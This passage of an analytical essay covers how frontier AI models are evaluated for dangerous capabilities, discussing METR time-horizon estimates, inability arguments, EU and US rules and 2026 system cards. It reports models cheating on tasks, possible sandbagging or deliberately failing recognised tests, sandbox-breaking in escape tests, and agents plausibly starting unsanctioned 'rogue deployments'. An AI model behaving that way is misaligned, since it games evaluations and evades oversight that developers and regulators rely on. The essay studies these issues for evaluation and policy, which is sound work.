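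The Mythos score was above the worst case projected for April, but this doesn't show that the projection failed. The projection was for OpenAI's models, and the two figures come from different sets of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, and there is no simple way to convert old figures into new ones.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Seven months earlier, the treatment of cheating had changed the estimate by about an hour. METR did not consider any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, and it based its conclusion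 that the model could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

Companies' arguments about their own models face the same difficulty. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Other evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Such reports can appear only after a release, so their absence can't help a company decide whether to release a model.

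### Barnett and Thiergart's objection

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that inability arguments require more than evaluations can show. They say tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance. Someone with a better scaffold, more training data or a new way of using the model may succeed where the evaluators failed. The paper's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, whose score on Meta's buffer overflow problems rose from 0.05 to 1.00.

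They add that a model may learn during a task. If it is nearly good enough at each part of an attack, it might learn the rest from what it reads. It could then fail a separate test of each part and still be able to carry out the whole attack.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that an inability argument could work in principle for misuse. Evaluators need to find only the capabilities that attackers could find. To be confident that they have found them all, they have to be better than the attackers at finding them, which is realistic if the attackers are amateurs but much less so if the attacker is a state whose abilities are secret. Barnett and Thiergart note that a state may have little reason to use a model that is no better than its own experts, unless the model makes an attack much cheaper or allows it on a far larger scale.

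They see no such solution when the danger is a model acting for itself, because the model might use abilities that no human evaluator discovered. Redwood describes the same difficulty but is more hopeful that experiments could show when elicitation works.

In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators require developers to state and justify assumptions like the five premises, and to stop development if they can't justify them. Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well, so the rule would be very strict.

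### Safety margins

One reply is to set the threshold well below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Goemans and colleagues suggest this margin to account for techniques that attackers keep secret. In the inequalities above, the margin is a generous value of d.

The size of the margin is hard to choose. METR's 2024 elicitation work raised a GPT-4 agent's score by 8 points, which a 15-point margin would have covered. Project Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 95 points. A margin large enough to cover that increase would be useless, because even a model that scored zero would not qualify as safe. A 15-point margin is therefore reasonable only after the evaluators have fixed the obvious problems with elicitation, such as a missing command line.

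Developers also need a margin for progress between tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a time horizon of 20 hours is dangerous and the next test is six months away. On METR's revised tasks, time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is a 2.6-fold increase in six months. The measured horizon would therefore need to be below about 7.6 hours today. Since 2024, the doubling time has been 89 days, which would lower the limit to about 4.8 hours.

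This calculation assumes steady progress. Developers hope that less dangerous abilities will appear first and serve as a warning, but Barnett and Thiergart object that the warning might come too late or not at all. The more dangerous abilities might follow before the next test, or one technical advance might produce both at once. METR's projection had the same limitation because it excluded major breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power.

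### Advantages that attackers lack

Evaluators can also compensate for what they might miss by giving themselves better resources than attackers have, such as a version of the model trained for the dangerous task, the target's source code, or a much larger token budget.

Barnett and Thiergart accept this reply only if attackers can't get the same advantages. An inability argument that relies on retraining the model therefore depends on the developer keeping the weights secure. The developer of an open-weight model loses this advantage at release.

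Better access also doesn't make up for a lack of time or ideas. A few evaluators with two weeks may miss a technique that thousands of users find within a year. Redwood answers that evaluators can use the technique too once users publish it.

### Testing again when something changes

Redwood suggests treating deployment as a series of short periods in which conditions stay roughly the same. Evaluators test the model under the conditions of one period and repeat the test when scaffolds or training methods improve. That way, they only have to match the techniques available now rather than predict what the whole research community will invent.

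Developers need to repeat tests when a model's resources change, as well as on scheduled dates. Connecting a model to the internet, giving it a lasting memory or starting to sell a fine-tuning service changes the resources that the inability argument depended on, even if the weights are the same. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains that engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

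Retesting a model helps little once a company has published its weights or someone has stolen them, so in those cases the original argument has to cover every later improvement in tools.

METR has moved towards regular testing of whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. It expected the conclusion about robustness to weaken substantially within months. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists another exercise from August to October 2026.

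### Why a success needs fewer assumptions

If a model breaks into a test network, evaluators don't need to show that the elicitation was good enough or that the model wasn't holding back, since a better scaffold or more effort could only have made the result more alarming. The evaluators still have to show that the model didn't rely on a shortcut that would fail elsewhere, that a real attacker would have similar tools, and that the network resembles a real target. They would also have to show the last two if the model had failed.

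An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass a careful test 90% of the time, but would pass a careless one, with a poor scaffold and a small budget, only 30% of the time. A model without the ability would pass either test 1% of the time, through some shortcut. The table shows how likely the ability is after each result, using Bayes' rule.

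| Test | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 99% | 9% |
| Careless | 97% | 41% |

A success is almost as convincing in the careless test as in the careful one, but a failure in the careless test shows very little. Barnett and Thiergart are right that a failure never proves inability, but a failure in a careful test can be strong evidence if the evaluators can justify the 90% figure, which is most of the work in an inability argument.

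The value of a success as evidence depends more on ruling out shortcuts. If a model without the ability could pass the careless test 20% of the time by cheating, a success would raise the probability that a model has the ability to only 60%. This is why GPT-5.6 Sol's high scores were hard to interpret.

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) proves a related result about testing models that may not cooperate. Suppose an evaluator knows which of two programs contains a flaw. A model that can't tell the programs apart has to respond to both in the same way, so passing a suitable test shows that a model can tell them apart. Failing doesn't show that it can't, because a model could fail on purpose. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on a model's behaviour has to assume that the model cooperates. The proof covers only the ability to tell things apart, which is necessary for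 an attack but not sufficient.

Once a model has clearly succeeded at a task, its developer can only claim that it can't do something harder. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having dangerous capabilities related to making known chemical and biological weapons. Its claim that the model lacks such capabilities covers only new weapons.

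## What rules require and what developers report

Outsiders need to know the test conditions to judge whether the results support a claim that a model can't do something. Each premise of such a claim depends on details like the model's tools, token budget and version. Until recently, developers decided for themselves how thoroughly to test and how much to disclose. European and American rules now partly govern both decisions.

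### Who has to follow the European rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The article doesn't specify what the evaluation should consist of.

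The explanation is in a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while others have to show this another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list, but Article 55 still applies to any model with systemic risk that they offer in the EU.

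These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to evaluate matters most here because the Commission could run its own test with different tools and a larger budget.

### Affordances and elicitation in the Code

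*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, treats affordances as a potential source of risk, separate from capabilities and propensities. It lists them with other features of a model and its release, including access to tools, computing power and physical systems, the degree of human oversight, the number of users, and how easily someone could steal the model or remove its safeguards. It lists the ability to use tools under capabilities instead, and so separates having a browser from knowing how to use one, much as Sharkey and colleagues did.

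A company that gives an existing model new tools may have to evaluate it again. Signatories must run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life, and the Code lists changes in affordances or in computing power at the time of use as possible triggers. A company can skip outside testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model doesn't qualify if it has affordances that would foreseeably add a material risk, even if its benchmark scores are no higher.

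Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to minimise the risk that evaluators draw out too little of the model's ability and the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging. Examples include adjusting computation, scaffolds and tools, training the model further, and improving its prompts. At a minimum, evaluators must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" and match the model's expected use, such as the scaffold and tools it will have in planned products.

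For the ransom gang in the earlier example, the first standard requires a test with a custom scaffold and a budget the gang could afford. If the developer also plans to sell the model as an office assistant that can read a company's email, the second standard requires some tests to give the model email access, even if the gang would never have it. Developers also have to consider how people use similar models, so a company can't ignore a common kind of agent just because it doesn't sell one.

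Both standards are minimums, and the Code sets no token limit or number of attempts for meeting them, so two developers could test for the same threat with budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, and each could argue that its budget matched the attacker's. The choice of budget can change the results considerably, as the AI Security Institute's tests at those two budgets showed.

Samwald and colleagues specify that evaluators need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can find bugs and refusals that lower the score. They also need enough time, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days suits most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must test the model too, unless the model counts as similarly safe or the company has searched for such evaluators and found none. The company must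 not store or analyse the outside evaluators' test runs without their permission.

The Code requires evaluations to be reproducible, but mostly not by the public. Signatories send a full report to the Commission's AI Office. They publish a summary only where the risks make one necessary, and they may remove details to protect safeguards and commercial secrets.

### American guidelines and state laws

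The closest American document is NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published its second public draft in January 2025. Like the Code, the draft starts from descriptions of who might misuse a model and how, and recommends measuring the risk, particularly the marginal risk, before release.

The draft is narrower than the Code because it covers only deliberate misuse, not harmful actions a model takes on its own. It is also voluntary, and ignoring it breaks no law, whereas a company that ignores the European Code must still satisfy Article 55.

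California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these larger developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full version for five years. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

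California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose assessments they carry out under their own safety frameworks. It doesn't prescribe the tests, and a summary can satisfy it without mentioning tools, tokens or attempts. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep records detailed enough for a third party to replicate their tests. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027.

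### What eight developers disclosed in 2025

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, checked what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation, using Appendix 3.2 of the Code as its standard.

| Developer and model | What the developer reported about elicitation |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits, repeated attempts, tools, scaffolds, prompts revised after failures, helpful-only versions |
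| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Twelve attempts at hacking challenges, tools; also further training, scaffolds and prompts, without specifying the tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds, tools, prompts, 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests, time limits in AI research tests |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned |
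| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned |

The five developers in the lower rows may have done some elicitation without describing it. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 also came out before the Code, but so did Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which Google DeepMind reported a good deal. The three developers that disclosed their methods have all signed the Code, but companies that already published such details had less to lose by signing, so this doesn't show that signing made them more open.

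Even the fuller disclosures vary in usefulness. Google DeepMind reported 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours on its AI research tests. Each set totals about 32 hours, so a reader can compare many short attempts with fewer long ones. OpenAI disclosed that it had used further training and scaffolds "where relevant", in the Institute's words, but a reader couldn't tell which scores came from a specially trained model. Without that training, a biology score could measure a model's refusals rather than its knowledge, as it did for gpt-oss.

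Developers also differed in how much they explained about their tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records one set of eight cyber challenges that measured four skills, including reconnaissance and avoiding detection, and gave the model Bash and Python. Another entry describes threat-modelling exercises and challenges built around particular capabilities, but gives very little information about the actions the model could take.

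Some developers have since published more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes its methods and results for biological, chemical and other weapons, cybersecurity, and harmful manipulation. Grok 4.20 can run as a single agent or as several working together, so the Code's standard on expected use seems to call for tests of both. Meta has published a safety and preparedness report for its Muse Spark model.

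### The newest system cards

In October and November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. All three companies are signatories. Their own documents are long, and outside testers and commentators have also described what the tests involved.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design tested Anthropic's model before its release. In Anthropic's own CVE Rediscovery test, the model found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software flaws. Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%.

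For biology, Anthropic gave teams 16 hours to work with the model. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. One scenario involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the teams had significant trouble with the product and its tools. If that trouble had an easy fix, it would count as spurious under METR's guidelines, and the exercise understated what the model could add.

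According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, four outside groups helped OpenAI test the model. The AI Security Institute and Irregular tested its hacking skills, and SecureBio and Sequitur Research tested its biology capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that informed each threshold decision from "additional informational assessments".

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation for cyberattack and manipulation, and on independent outside testing in all three areas of misuse. It also has a section on whether the model recognised the biology and other weapons tests and underperformed on purpose. Its main conclusion, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is that Google DeepMind can't rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching thresholds for cyberattack, biological information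 and evading oversight.

The table combines the companies' documents with these outside accounts. A dash marks a detail that the accounts don't include, though a company's full document may include it.

| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Biology teams had trouble with tools; which ones: – | – | – |
| Environment | 1,829 published flaws; for escape tests, a deliberately weakened sandbox | Zero Energy: simulated company network, no internet, no login details | – |
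| Token or time budget | Biology exercise: 16 hours; tokens: – | Zero Energy: median run about 15 hours and $168; limit: – | – |
| Attempts | – | Zero Energy: 12 | – |
| Model version | METR tested an early version | Versions with and without safeguards | Threshold conclusions concern the model without safeguards |
| Outside testers | AI Security Institute, METR, Frontier Design | AI Security Institute, Irregular, SecureBio, Sequitur Research | Outside tests in all three misuse areas; names: – |

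The outside testers' entries are the most precise. The AI Security Institute disclosed a mistake in Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Mathur reports that a setup error gave OpenAI's models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so the test didn't measure whether they could break in from outside. Without that disclosure, "12 successes out of 12" would have looked like a stronger result than it was. The institute had not planted a route through the network, so the models had to find their own. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that the tested models lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks, and that the institute regards its results as a minimum.

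### Different versions of one model

Which version of a model was tested deserves more attention than it usually gets, because one name can cover several versions. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of the same underlying model. One had the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests switched off, one had no biological safeguards, and others were set up as the public would get them.

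An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers rarely refused questions about evading the screening of DNA orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards also refused throughout. A card that reported only "GPT-6.2 Astra refused" would have been accurate for just some of the variants.

SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. That is 15 weekdays, compared with 20 in the Code's example, and it didn't get the updated launch candidates until November 6. The Code allows less time when a method isn't new, and SecureBio already had its benchmarks, but a group that had to build a test from scratch would have struggled.

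METR had a different problem with Claude Mythos 5.2. It tested an early version that, in the words Mowshowitz quotes, "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". METR thought it unlikely that the early version could fully automate Anthropic's research, and the released model should be less able to, so for a safety conclusion the mismatch errs on the side of caution. But METR's results don't measure the model that customers use.

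The settings can also differ within one document. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and capability tests at the highest setting "to get an upper bound of capabilities". The choice makes sense, but "upper bound" is the wrong term because, under OpenAI's own framework, such results are lower bounds.

### Which results a reader could reproduce or compare

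The 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery is easier to reproduce because all the flaws are already public. Anyone trying would still need to know which 1,829 flaws Anthropic chose, what the model could see and run, and how Anthropic scored an answer. They would also need access to Mythos, which organisations can apply for, so reproduction is possible for some of them. The broadly available version, Fable 5.2, has the same underlying model, but its classifiers block tasks such as writing exploits, and Anthropic then serves an answer from the older Opus 4.8. A test run on Fable might therefore partly measure Opus 4.8.

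Mowshowitz quotes descriptions of OpenAI's tests of AI research skill, which also vary in how far outsiders can reproduce them. In NanoGPT, a model tries to shorten the training of a small language model, and an outsider with suitable hardware could attempt something similar. Another test uses code and logs from OpenAI's own failed experiments, and in a third the model must write a fast program for an OpenAI chip. Nobody outside the company can repeat those two as they stand.

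Comparisons between models are often more reliable than the scores themselves, provided that the same tester used the same set-up. Anthropic's comparison, which shows an increase from 81.3% to 89.6%, meets this condition better than most because Anthropic disabled the older model's safeguards. The increase amounts to about 150 more flaws. On ExploitGym, another of Anthropic's cyber tests, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, or 39%. Some tasks are unsolvable, so this percentage understates the share of solvable tasks that the model solved, but the count could still show whether a later model does better.

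The two Astra models can also be compared on Zero Energy because the same setup error affected both. Both succeeded in every completed run, so the test can't show whether the newer model is more capable, only that it costs less than half as much to run. This may be why Irregular's tests found no improvement even though the AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier.

The biology results for GPT-6.2 Astra are harder to reconcile. OpenAI's tests for its High threshold showed slightly lower scores than before, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. He may be right, but the results could also differ without any holding back if the testers used different questions and model variants. Readers would need to know each tester's set-up to tell these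 explanations apart.

Comparing one company's model with another's is riskier still. Unless an outside tester has tested both models, a difference in scores may come from the tools or the budget. Comparisons over time within one company also need care, because developers revise their tests. OpenAI (2026) updated some of the alignment evaluations for GPT-6 Astra in September, after releasing the model, and added the new results to an appendix. The card's change log records this, and a score taken from the card should include a date.

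### Why developers withhold details

Developers have good reasons for keeping some information private. A scaffold that makes a model much better at hacking would be useful to criminals. Publishing a test's questions can ruin the test, because later models may learn the answers in training. Scaffolds and training methods are also valuable to competitors, and rules in both the US and Europe protect trade secrets.

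Companies sometimes give these reasons explicitly. In the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on their openness, Google declined to name its main sources of new human-written training data "for safety and security reasons". That explanation concerned training data and doesn't necessarily apply to tests. On a question about payments for licensed data, Google gave no reason. Mowshowitz attributes the vague description of Gemini 4 Argon's safeguards to trade secrecy, and complains that the report includes scores with no way to tell what they meant.

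Critics mostly accept that some details should stay private, but they complain that companies leave out much else. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues that an outsider should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the risk that remains. The essay concludes that where a step is missing, readers get a summary of the company's judgement and can only partly trace how the company reached it.

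*Mind the Mitigation Gap* more specifically calls for companies to publish results both with and without safeguards. It found that most published only one or the other. Neither result alone would have shown that GPT-4o, for example, had high dangerous capabilities and also complied with many harmful requests. For information too sensitive to publish, the paper recommends giving government agencies access to the model without safeguards. The Code similarly uses confidential reports and outside evaluators. This protects secrets, but the public has to trust that the regulator has enough skilled staff to find mistakes.

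Attackers would gain little from much of the information missing from the table, such as the fact that evaluators made 12 attempts, switched off the internet or allowed 50 million tokens. The AI Security Institute publishes such details about some of the most capable hacking models. A company could do the same while keeping its scaffold's code and test questions private. The commercial objection is somewhat stronger, because a token budget might indicate how efficiently a model works, but anyone who pays to use the model can measure that.

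Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, has asked companies to report their results and explain how they interpret them. He also wants better elicitation and real accountability, but acknowledges that these require more of companies. A full explanation would need to state what result would have changed the company's decision. Mowshowitz asks Anthropic for this on both the biology and the cyber tests of Mythos 5.2. The scores rose, but the company concluded that the model remained below the next threshold, and readers could not tell what score would have crossed it.

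Anthropic's threshold for AI research was clearer, and outsiders could dispute the decision. In the system card, Anthropic said it believed that using the model internally did not double the pace of its AI research. Mowshowitz objected that the estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, so a doubling was well within the range. The day after the release, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.
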